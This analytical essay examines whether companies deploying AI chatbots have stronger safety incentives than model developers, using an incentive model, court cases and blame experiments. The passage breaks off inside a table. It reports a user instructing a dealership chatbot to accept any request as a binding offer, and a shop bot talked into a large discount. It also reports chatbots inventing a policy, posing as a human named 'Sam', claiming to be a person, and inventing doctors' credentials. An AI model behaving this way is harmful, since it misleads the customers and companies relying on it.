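# Do companies that deploy AI have stronger reputational incentives for safety than the developers of the models?

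## Developers, deployers and the claim about blame

An organisation that offers an AI chatbot to the public often runs it on a language model that another firm trained. An airline, for example, pays for access to a model, gives it instructions and company documents, and offers the chatbot on its website under its own name. If the chatbot gives a passenger wrong advice, the passenger sees the airline's logo and may never learn who trained the model. This is the basis for the claim that the company that takes the blame has the most to lose, and so has stronger reasons than the model's developer to prevent mistakes.

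The *developer* is the firm that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, here the airline. Often a *vendor* builds a product on the developer's model and sells it to deployers. The *user* is the person who types the question. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation *upstream* of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient *downstream*. Roles can overlap. OpenAI is a developer when an airline uses its models, but it is both developer and deployer when someone uses ChatGPT, which shows the user only OpenAI's name.

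These terms vary between sources. The EU's AI Act calls the developer of an AI system a "provider", and Anthropic calls the businesses that build on its models "operators". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for the firm in the middle and would call the airline a "user".

### From the passenger to the developer

Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and a passenger asks the chatbot on its website whether she can have cash instead of a voucher. *ASAPP's GenerativeAgent*, by Kurup, Mukhi and Corbat, describes how a product that the vendor ASAPP sells to airlines handles such a question. A small model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, checks that the question is safe and within the chatbot's scope. The larger Claude Sonnet works out what to do, with access to live booking and flight data and retrieved documents. It also verifies the answer,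 and a human employee can help in complex cases.

A wrong answer can start at any of these points. The model may have picked up another airline's refund rules in training. The system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation, may leave out vouchers. The refund page the software retrieves may be out of date, and an output check that relies on the same page will then miss the error.

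| Party | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| User | The answer and the airline's name | The wording of her question |
| Deployer | Conversations, complaints, its own refund policy | Policy documents, system prompt, human review, choice of supplier |
| Vendor | Conversations on its platform, its own test results | Retrieval software, input and output filters, choice of model |
| Developer | Training data, its own tests, whatever traffic its terms let it keep | Training data and the model itself, for all customers at once |

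Deployers know their own business and customers better than developers do. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith imagine an airline whose system prompt reads "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." The instruction looks odd out of context, but the airline is likely worried that passengers might take a remark about the weather as an authoritative forecast of delays. A developer that serves thousands of industries would not think of that. Askell and Carlsmith also note that operators accept responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms when they agree to Anthropic's policies, even though they often do not watch conversations as they happen.

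The developer usually knows even less about the passenger's exchange. OpenAI does not train on data that businesses send through its programming interface unless they opt in. It keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to catch abuse, and approved customers can have their content left out of those logs. If an airline uses a model through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, Amazon does not share prompts or answers with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. That holds even for the Claude Fable 5 models, because Amazon carries out the human review that Anthropic requires as a condition of access.

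So the one firm that could retrain the model may never learn of a bad refund answer unless somebody downstream reports it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warned that companies serving customers directly may lack the power or access to fix every risk, and that they need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. Developers also need to share what they know with deployers. As Reed and colleagues point out, developers know their models' common failures without knowing how customers will use them, while deployers know the use but may not know the failures.

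Ryanair's chatbot illustrates what a large deployer can do with the part of an AI system it controls. The airline built the chatbot with a vendor, Cation Consulting, on an Amazon model. AWS's *Transforming customer service with agentic AI and Amazon Nova at Ryanair* reports that Ryanair compared five models on 12,000 real customer questions, and that the system scores every answer before the customer sees it. It also reports 94% accuracy and 120,000 customer chats a day. AWS is advertising its own product and does not define accuracy, but if 6% of 120,000 daily answers are wrong, the chatbot gives 7,200 wrong answers a day despite this testing and scoring.

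### The argument for the claim

The premise has some support in practice. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invent. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. The argument is that customers punish the company they can see, which is the deployer. The deployer needs those customers to come back, and it knows better than anyone upstream how a wrong answer will affect them. It will therefore test, filter and keep people on hand, or demand care from its suppliers. If enough deployers demand it, the developer with the safer model will win their business.

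*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the premise mathematically by assuming that only downstream firms bear the cost of safety accidents. Its example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy makes this assumption because the developer does not fully control how its customers further train and deploy the system, but the paper does not measure who bears the cost.

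NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, discusses the same idea as a matter of policy in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). The Center for Data Innovation, responding to the agency's consultation, wanted regulators to focus on operators because operators make the decisions that matter most for society. NTIA wanted both developers and deployers to be accountable, since developers have privileged knowledge and may be better placed to manage certain risks.

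Some deployers appear to pass the pressure on to developers. In *Responsibility for AI*, a record of a Singapore roundtable of industry, government and academic participants, Norhashim reports that banks negotiate specific terms with developers because the banks are directly liable when their AI systems fail. Participants also worried that developers might have too little economic reason to act early, and that deployers cannot choose a more responsible supplier if the suppliers are all much alike. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another, which weakens any threat to leave.

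### Exposure is not incentive

A firm's *reputational exposure* is the loss of custom, trust or market value it can expect if people link an incident to its name. Its *safety incentive* is the loss it avoids for itself by spending a little more on safety. The argument from blame slides from one to the other, and they can differ a great deal:

incentive = (fall in incident probability per unit of effort) × (total loss) × (share of the loss the firm bears)

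The last two terms together are the firm's exposure, which includes legal and other costs as well as reputational ones. Displaying the firm's name on the screen raises the share but doesn't change the first term, which depends on what the firm can fix and at what cost.

Suppose a chatbot incident would cost $1 million in total, and the deployer would bear 90% of that. For $50,000, the deployer could run tests that cut the yearly risk of the incident by 2 percentage points. The tests would save it 0.02 × $1,000,000 × 0.9 = $18,000 a year, so it does not run them. More blame would not change this decision, because even a deployer that bore the entire loss would save only $20,000 a year.

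The developer in the example supplies 1,000 deployers like this one. A $500,000 training fix would cut the risk by 2 percentage points at each of them, saving 1,000 × 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20 million a year. To break even, the developer must receive 2.5% of that saving, for example by keeping customers it would otherwise have lost. If it receives 5%, the fix is worth $1 million to it, so it makes the fix. If it receives only 1%, the fix is worth $200,000 to it, so it leaves the model as it is, even though the chain as a whole loses $20 million a year that the fix would have saved.

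A deployer that bears 90% of the loss gets back 36 cents per dollar spent. The developer gets back $2 if its share is 5% and 40 cents if its share is 1%. In both cases the deployer has the weaker incentive, even though it bears nearly all of the loss.

I chose no real firm's figures for this, and other figures would reverse the result.

Tests that kept working for three years would save the deployer $54,000 and pay for themselves. Correcting an out-of-date refund page for $5,000 would also pay for itself if it reduced the risk by the same amount, and the developer could not fix that page by retraining the model. The deployer's incentive is strongest for faults in its own documents and instructions, while the developer's is strongest for faults that the model repeats wherever it is used.

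The share of the loss that a company bears matters most when the harm falls on outsiders. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved, both developers and deployers, had filed with the US securities regulator. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to areas such as the information ecosystem or democratic processes. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, the incident matched a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. When changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, nothing in Alphabet's filings before or after matched the incident. Companies disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would care about,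 so the gap is evidence about which harms they expect to pay for, though it does not measure what any incident cost them.

### Five links

For blame on deployers to make models safer, a chain of five links has to hold:

1. Blame. The public holds the deployer responsible, and not the developer or nobody in particular.
2. Cost. The blame takes away customers, trust or market value in an amount the deployer notices.
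3. Payment. The deployer bears that cost itself after contracts and insurance have done their work.
4. Care. It responds by making the system safer or demanding a safer one. It could instead add a disclaimer or switch the chatbot off.
5. Transmission. Enough of the loss, or of the demand, reaches the developer to change what it does to the model.

If a contract makes the developer reimburse the deployer, the deployer has less reason to be careful and the developer has more. That would count against the claim that deployers have the stronger incentive, but it might do more than public blame to make the model safer.

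### Everyday errors and severe harms

False refund advice is an *everyday error*, meaning one that is frequent and does limited damage. A *severe harm* is rare and does very large or irreversible damage, as when someone uses a model to help carry out a major attack. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, and there are good reasons not to apply an answer about one kind to the other.

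A company cannot lose more than it has, so a deployer worth $100 million that contributes to $10 billion of damage bears at most 1% of the loss, however much the public blames it. Deployers also have less experience with rare failures. An airline whose AI gives thousands of wrong answers a day can see whether a new filter helps, but a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a test of 12,000 questions, so the deployer has no good estimate of how much its efforts reduce the risk.

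Severe harms can also be harder to attribute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. A misled passenger knows which website she used, but the victim of an attack may never find out that a chatbot was involved or which company it came from.

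Deployers also cannot see some of the warning signs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that certain serious risks show up only across several interactions, for instance when people coordinate across accounts or repeatedly probe a model's safeguards. If someone spread such requests over five companies' chatbots, each company would see only a harmless-looking fragment. Detecting the pattern requires monitoring across customers, which a deployer usually cannot do.

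## What happened when companies' chatbots failed

If the public blames the deployer when a chatbot fails, reports of such failures should show it. The best-documented incidents happened between 2022 and 2026, at airlines, supermarkets, a car dealership, a delivery firm, a software company and a German beauty clinic. The relevant facts about each incident are what the system did, whom the coverage named, whether anyone identified a vendor or developer, what the failure cost, and what the company changed afterwards. These incidents were all everyday errors, so they are poor evidence about severe harms.

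### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, but the policy on that page did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for about C$1,640 in total and applied for the reduction within a week.

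*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, describes what happened next. Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2023, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, but Moffatt did not take it. Moffatt then claimed C$880 without a lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

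Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". Retellings often present his summary as the airline's own argument, as Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) does.

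Rivers found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a claimant has to show that the other side owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site, but Rivers answered that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Air Canada also pointed to the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy.

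The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. If awards like this were a deployer's only cost from chatbot failures, a C$50,000 round of testing would have to prevent 62 of them to pay for itself. In *A Word of Caution*, the law firm McMillan called the damages relatively nominal but noted that the decision had already made international news. It advised companies in similar disputes to think hard about settling out of court.

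McMillan also noted that it is unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI, which most coverage leaves out. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may have been a rule-based system, which picks a prewritten reply when it recognises certain keywords, and in that case the mistake could have been an out-of-date script. This is more plausible because Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even so, Schneier on Security calls it an "AI chatbot", and PYMNTS presents the case as one of AI hallucination, meaning false output that a model makes up.

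The decision did not name a vendor. If the chatbot was rule-based, there was also no model developer to blame, so the case could not show that the public blames deployers instead of developers. It would still matter for deployers, because Rivers's reasoning did not depend on the technology. Rivers held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

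### Customers who set out to break the chatbot

In several of the most publicized incidents, someone noticed that a company's chatbot would do almost anything it was asked and tested its limits. No customer was misled in these incidents.

In August 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered a recipe generator called Savey Meal-bot, which suggested meals from the leftovers a shopper typed in. The Guardian reported that when users entered household products instead, the bot suggested mosquito-repellent roast potatoes and an "aromatic water mix" of bleach, ammonia and water, which gives off toxic gas. Some reports identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the headlines were about the supermarket. Pak'nSave said that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately and that it would keep fine-tuning its controls. The tool carried a notice that no human reviewed the recipes.

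Four months later, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, became a joke on social media. Its website had a chatbot from the vendor Fullpath, and the chat window displayed the words "Powered by ChatGPT". Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large, expensive car, for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. The dealership did not sell him the car, and it took the chatbot down. Fullpath's chief executive told Business Insider that ordinary shoppers do not behave like this and mostly ask about things such as service appointments.

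This case came closest to showing the public every company in the chain. Between them, reports named the dealership, Chevrolet, its parent company General Motors, Fullpath and ChatGPT. The dealership still had to decide whether to keep the chatbot, and people were laughing at the dealership's offer. Fullpath could better fix the problem because it also supplied chatbots to other dealerships and could change the instructions for all of them.

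The parcel company DPD had a similar experience in Britain in January 2024, when its chatbot could neither find a missing parcel for Ashley Beauchamp, a musician, nor give him a number to call. He started asking it for other things, and it swore at him, wrote a poem about how useless it was, and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. The BBC reported that his post about it had 800,000 views within a day. DPD said an error had occurred after a system update, and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat and was updating it. It did not name a supplier, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update changed the model, a vendor's software or DPD's own instructions.

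For a customer, the chatbot's useless answer about the parcel was a more serious failure than its swearing, but it would never have made the news without the swearing. A company that wants to avoid similar coverage could block profanity without improving its parcel tracking, which would reduce its reputational risk but do almost nothing for its customers.

Manipulating a chatbot can also cost the company money. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal post by Hinojosa, describes a small British shop whose chatbot reportedly issued a code for 80% off after a customer spent an hour persuading it to raise a discount. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the shop cancelled. The account rests on a single social media post. If it is accurate, the shop avoided the loss by refusing to honour the code, and the customer could then only argue that the shop had let the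 chatbot appear authorised to set prices.

### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, the AI support system at Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, invented a policy without anyone trying to trick it. Some users had found that Cursor logged them out when they moved from one computer to another. When one of them emailed support, the system replied as "Sam" that this was expected under a new policy allowing one device per subscription. Nothing in the reply made clear that Sam was an AI.

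PYMNTS would call this a confabulation, because the system had no answer and made up one that sounded like company policy. The reply came through the official support channel, so users had good reason to believe it. They complained on Reddit, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then said publicly that users could work on several machines and that the answer had come from a front-line AI support bot. Anysphere refunded the user who had first complained and began labelling AI replies to support emails. The coverage named Cursor but not the model that had written the email, although Cursor's users were software developers who knew the leading models by name.

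In this case customers punished the deployer by threatening to take their business elsewhere, which fits the argument from blame. But for the first few hours they were angry about a restriction they thought the company had chosen. The false answer did damage because people took it for an honest statement by Anysphere. If they had known that an AI wrote it, some might have checked before cancelling. The label may therefore reduce the harm from another invented policy without making one less likely.

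### Delta and its pricing vendor

The vendor's name was widely known in the 2025 dispute over Delta Air Lines' fares, although the case involved neither a chatbot nor an obvious error. Delta had told investors that software from Fetcherr, an Israeli company, was helping to set about 3% of its domestic fares, and that it wanted to reach 20% by the end of the year. In July, US senators Ruben Gallego, Mark Warner and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Delta because they were worried that the airline would use personal data to charge each passenger as much as that passenger would pay.

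Delta replied that it had never used, and did not plan to use, any product that set individual prices from personal data. It said Fetcherr's software works with aggregated data and supports Delta's own pricing staff. The airline did not announce an end to the arrangement. The chief executive of American Airlines, a competitor, had meanwhile criticised using AI to trick customers over fares.

The senators addressed their letter to Delta even though they knew which firm had supplied the software. This is some evidence that naming a supplier does not shift the blame to it. It is weaker evidence about who gets blamed when a model is faulty, because the senators objected to how Delta might use the software to set prices, and the airline is the natural company to ask about that.

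### Woolworths and the "angry mother"

In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported odd phone calls with its AI assistant, Olive. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) quotes a user who said that Olive kept claiming to be a real person and talked about memories of its mother and her angry voice. Olive often began telling these family stories after a customer answered its routine request for a date of birth.

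This time some of the coverage did name a developer. Roche (2026), in *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*, pointed out that Woolworths had recently expanded Olive in a partnership with Google Cloud, and connected the calls with concerns about the safety of generative AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists Woolworths as the deployer, but its headline for the incident, in *Woolworths Group*, places the anecdotes "After Gemini Upgrade". Gemini is Google's family of models.

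Woolworths said that its assistant, Olive, had been around since 2018 and that people had written its replies about birthdays, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*. The Sizzle's *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother* also reports that the company said the replies were scripted intentionally, were not AI hallucinations, and would stop.

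If Woolworths is right, the press linked Google to lines that a person wrote, perhaps years before Google was involved. The explanation is more believable because a deployer looking for someone else to blame would be unlikely to volunteer it. But Woolworths did have something to gain from it, since silly jokes written by a person are less alarming than an AI that makes things up. Its account also doesn't rule out that the expansion changed when Olive used the old lines.

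Removing the scripts may not have been enough. The University of Sydney commentary *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) reported problems in further testing of Olive and treated the episode as a sign of deeper trouble with how Woolworths had introduced the chatbot. It concluded that a company cannot outsource accountability to an algorithm.

Publicity can push a company to settle a complaint without fixing the AI tool behind it. According to a CBC News report shared in ValueSubtracted's forum post *BMW dealership reinstated the AI offer after hearing from CBC News*, a Canadian BMW dealership was contacted by CBC and then restored an offer its AI tool had made to a customer. Honouring the offer satisfies the customer and the journalist, but it doesn't stop the tool from making another.

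### What a German court decided in 2026

The most detailed ruling on a company's chatbot came from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in western Germany, on 12 May 2026. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot on its website answered questions and booked appointments.

On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. When asked what specialist titles they held, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. In answer to a third question, it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. Each time it offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and two of the three titles do not exist in Germany.

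The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Aesthetify a warning letter a week later, asking for €260 towards its costs and a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off at once. It later had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and had a filter added to remove the word from the chatbot's answers. The company admitted the statements were false but neither signed the promise nor paid the €260. The association sued and has published the judgment.

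In its defence, Aesthetify said that another firm, Curia Consulting, had built, configured and trained the chatbot using only Aesthetify's own web pages and lists of common questions. These contained no false statements about the doctors' qualifications. The company also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could establish whether the error came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination.

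The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool that Aesthetify used to talk to potential patients, and its answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct. German unfair competition law holds a company responsible for contractors it engages, so Curia's role did not excuse Aesthetify. Aesthetify was responsible even though no human had approved the individual answers. The court compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a customer's inputs without human involvement. Germany's highest civil court had already treated what such software does as the conduct of the business behind it.

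The court concluded that Aesthetify had decisive influence over what the chatbot told people, mainly because the company had been able to stop the false answers with an instruction and a filter. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable precautions. Patients considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company could have added the same safeguards before launch.

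Aesthetify also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they read. The court found no basis for this. It reasoned that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it had expected patients to distrust it. The court left open whether it would decide differently if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question. Bakke's exchange about the one-dollar car would be closer to that situation.

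Aesthetify initially had to pay only €260 plus interest and the costs of the case. But the court threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach of its order, or detention of the managing directors, so the company has a strong reason to keep its filter working. It has much less reason to ask why the underlying model invents qualifications, since filtering one word is enough to comply. The same model could still give a dentist a false title on another company's website, and the judgment does not identify the model or its developer.

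The headlines did not mention Curia either. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) and OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026) both put the doctors in their headlines although the company was the defendant, probably because the two men are the public faces of the business. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had given Aesthetify leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

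### How far the rulings go

DLA Piper reads the Canadian and German decisions as signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots say, meaning liable no matter how careful they were. That reading fits the German ruling better than the Canadian one, in which Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. The airline gave him almost no evidence that it had. A deployer with test results and a record of correcting errors quickly might do better before a similar tribunal.

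The standard of liability affects companies' incentives. If a company is liable only for carelessness, testing can both prevent some errors and provide a defence when one gets through. Under strict liability, testing provides no defence, and the company also has to pay for errors that no reasonable test would have caught. In either case, the claimant can bring a claim against the deployer without working out which firm caused the mistake.

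Schneier on Security supports this result with an analogy to employees. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for inaccuracies in them, so it should be liable when it gives the same job to an AI. The analogy explains why the customer should be able to claim from the deployer, but not whether the deployer should then be able to recover the money from a vendor or developer. Neither the Canadian nor the German decision dealt with that question.

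DLA Piper had found no US court decision like the Canadian or German ones by June 2026. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that they can still present evidence on foreseeability and on other parties' fault, so an airline sued there could try to show that its chatbot's developer was partly responsible. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 on following consumer law when using AI agents, including those that handle customer queries and refunds (Cooley, 2026).

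A Chinese court ruled differently in January 2026, in a case against a developer that offered its AI directly to the public. A man named Liang had asked the AI about a university. It invented a campus, insisted that the campus existed, and told him it would compensate him if it was wrong. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he did, for nearly 10,000 yuan. Sixth Tone reports that the court rejected the claim because an AI has no legal standing to make binding promises and the developer had not authorised this one. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, neither side appealed. The firm says Chinese courts now ask whether the provider of a generative AI service was at fault, and that they tolerate inaccurate answers more than illegal content.

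The Hangzhou and Hamm courts ruled differently on chatbot claims that neither company had authorised because they were deciding different questions. Liang wanted the Hangzhou court to enforce a promise. The Hamm case was about misleading advertising, so the consumer association did not need a contract or proof that any patient had lost money. Air Canada's case falls somewhere between the two because Moffatt won compensation for relying on the chatbot's bad advice, without Rivers having to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract.

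Despite the Hangzhou ruling, developers that serve the public directly can be held liable. In May 2026 a Munich court (LG München I, 2026) treated the AI summaries in Google's search results as Google's own content and held Google liable for false statements about companies.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the system did | Supplier identified publicly | Known direct cost | What the company changed |
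|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada (chat 2022, ruling 2024) | Gave wrong advice on claiming a bereavement fare | None; possibly no AI model involved | C$812.02 | Said it had noted the issue to update the chatbot |
| Pak'nSave (2023) | Suggested dangerous recipes from household products | OpenAI, in some reports | None made public | Promised to keep adjusting its controls |
| Chevrolet of Watsonville (2023) | Agreed to sell a car for $1 | Fullpath and ChatGPT | None made public; no sale | Took the chatbot down |
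| DPD (2024) | Swore and criticised DPD | None | None made public | Disabled the AI part for an update |
| Cursor (2025) | Invented a one-device policy | None for the support bot | A refund and an unknown number of cancellations | Labelled AI replies to support emails |
| Delta (2025) | Helped set fares; critics feared personalised prices | Fetcherr | None made public | Explained its use of the software |
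| Aesthetify (chat 2025, ruling 2026) | Gave two doctors false specialist titles | Curia Consulting, in the judgment | €260, interest and court costs | Switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction and a filter |
| Woolworths (2026) | Told callers about its "mother" | Google, in some reports | None made public | Said the scripted replies would stop |

In all eight cases the coverage named the deployer or the people who run it. This is weak evidence that the public blames deployers, because the way such cases come to light would produce much the same pattern anyway. A typical story starts with a customer's screenshot, which shows the deployer's logo, and a journalist can confirm it by calling the deployer's press office. Finding out which model was behind the chatbot takes more work, and the company may decline to say. Since the coverage reflects which firms people could see, it can't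 show whom they would have blamed had they known about every firm involved.

The selection also makes failures look rarer and stranger than they are. *AI Gone Wrong* (Mousicos, 2023) is a running list on the website Tech.co of AI errors that have made the news, and most lists of incidents depend on news coverage in a similar way. Yet Ryanair's chatbot alone may give about 2.6 million wrong answers a year, judging by its advertised accuracy. Most customers who get one will never notice, or will call a human and forget about it. Moffatt kept a screenshot, argued by email for months, did not accept a C$200 coupon and went to a tribunal, all for a few hundred dollars. If Moffatt had taken the coupon, the most famous case in the field would not exist, and companies that follow McMillan's advice to settle will keep similar cases out of the record.

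The table also can't show everything that vendors and developers did in response. Its last column lists changes that deployers announced or that came out in court, and several concern a single word or script. Vendors and developers may have done more in private. Fullpath could have rewritten the instructions for all its dealerships, or OpenAI could have trained its next model to resist demands like Bakke's, without announcing it. People who tried the trick again would have found that it no longer worked, but they couldn't have known whether the change came from a dealership's complaint, the developer's own tests or something else.

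## How people divide blame between the deploying firm and the developer

Experiments, unlike press coverage, can control which companies people know about. Researchers write a short story about an AI failure, choose which parties appear in it, and ask people to rate or divide the blame. Of four such projects from 2023 to 2026, only the oldest asked about the deploying firm and the developer separately. All four recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies.

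### Asking about both firms

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, 209 people read about Systemy, a local technology firm whose AI system turned down a job applicant called Taylor. In the other two, with 406 and 538 people, Taylor went to the emergency room of a hospital called West Medical with symptoms of a heart attack or, in some versions, kidney failure. An AI system classed the case as non-critical.

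Depending on the version of the story, the AI gave no reason for its decision, an ordinary reason such as a lack of experience, or a discriminatory one such as Taylor's being a woman. In the hospital stories, the researchers also varied whether Taylor saw a doctor and received medication or died without proper care after the same decision by the AI. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and the firm using it deserved. Lima and colleagues call the firms using the AI, Systemy and West Medical, "users", but they are deployers.

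Participants blamed both the developer and the deployer heavily in every story. One regression, which pools the three experiments, has baseline blame ratings of 4.1 for the deployer and 3.8 for the developer, before adjusting for the details of the story and how participants explained their ratings. That gap is about as large as its statistical uncertainty, so it is very weak evidence that people blame deployers more.

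The researchers also asked how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct. The hiring firm and the developer scored about the same, at 4.0 and 4.1. The hospital scored higher than the developer both times, 4.7 to 4.4 and 4.9 to 4.3. This fits the argument from blame a little better. But a hospital owes its patients care whether or not it uses AI, and people may expect less of an airline's chatbot.

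Different factors affected how much people blamed each firm. After allowing for the other changes to the story, the AI's reason explained 17%, 6% and 7% of the variation in developer blame across the three experiments, but only 8%, 2% and 1% of the variation in deployer blame. The patient's death explained more of the variation in blame on the deploying hospital (7% and 8%) than in blame on the developer (2% and 3%). Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each firm for what they think it controls. The developer decides how the system reaches its decisions, while the deployer decides whether to use it and on whom.

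If people judge chatbots in the same way, a developer has most to fear from answers that look like a flaw in the model, such as a racist remark, and a deployer from answers with bad consequences. West Medical did the same thing whether Taylor lived or died, so the blame a deployer faces depends partly on luck. The worst outcome in these stories was a single death, so they don't show how people would divide the blame for a disaster with thousands of victims.

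Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame both firms as much as they liked. The argument from blame, by contrast, tends to rest on the assumption that the amount of blame is fixed, so that blaming the deployer means blaming the developer less. There was some sign of such a trade-off among participants who wrote that somebody should have been overseeing the system, or that its operator was to blame. They gave the deployer about 0.4 points more blame and the developer about 0.4 points less. But those who stressed how the AI was programmed blamed the developer more without blaming the deployer any less.

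These experiments show that people are willing to blame developers when asked, but not that they would think of doing so themselves. The questionnaire specifically mentioned the developer, while a passenger who gets a wrong answer about a refund has no such prompt. The word "developer" is also ambiguous. Because Systemy was a technology firm, some participants may have pictured one of its own programmers instead of a separate company.

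The work is also early. It appeared in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and its participants had probably never used a modern chatbot when they answered. Participants in the 2026 experiments know the technology better, but none of those experiments repeats the comparison between the two firms.

### Blaming the AI itself

Deployers could escape some blame if customers held the software responsible. In Lima and colleagues' experiments, of the 993 participants whose explanations the researchers could classify, 417 cited the AI's own role in the decision. But on average, these 417 blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did.

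Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to such blame when people learn that an AI can't legally bear it. They asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors and judge two of four stories each, which produced 398 records. In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes data belonging to a shop that shares the server. The others involve a fake kidnapping call, a weight-loss plan that puts someone in hospital, and an unpublished novel that the AI reproduces for strangers.

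The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once, and the AI received some fault in about a quarter of the records. Jurors blamed the AI much more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They did so in 40% of the records about the novel and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in only 16% for the kidnapping call and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

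The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it. Three jurors had started with the same split for the leaked novel: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They dealt with the AI's 15% in different ways:

| Juror | Victim | Company | User | What happened to the AI's 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
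| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | The company took all of it |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Everyone's share grew in proportion |
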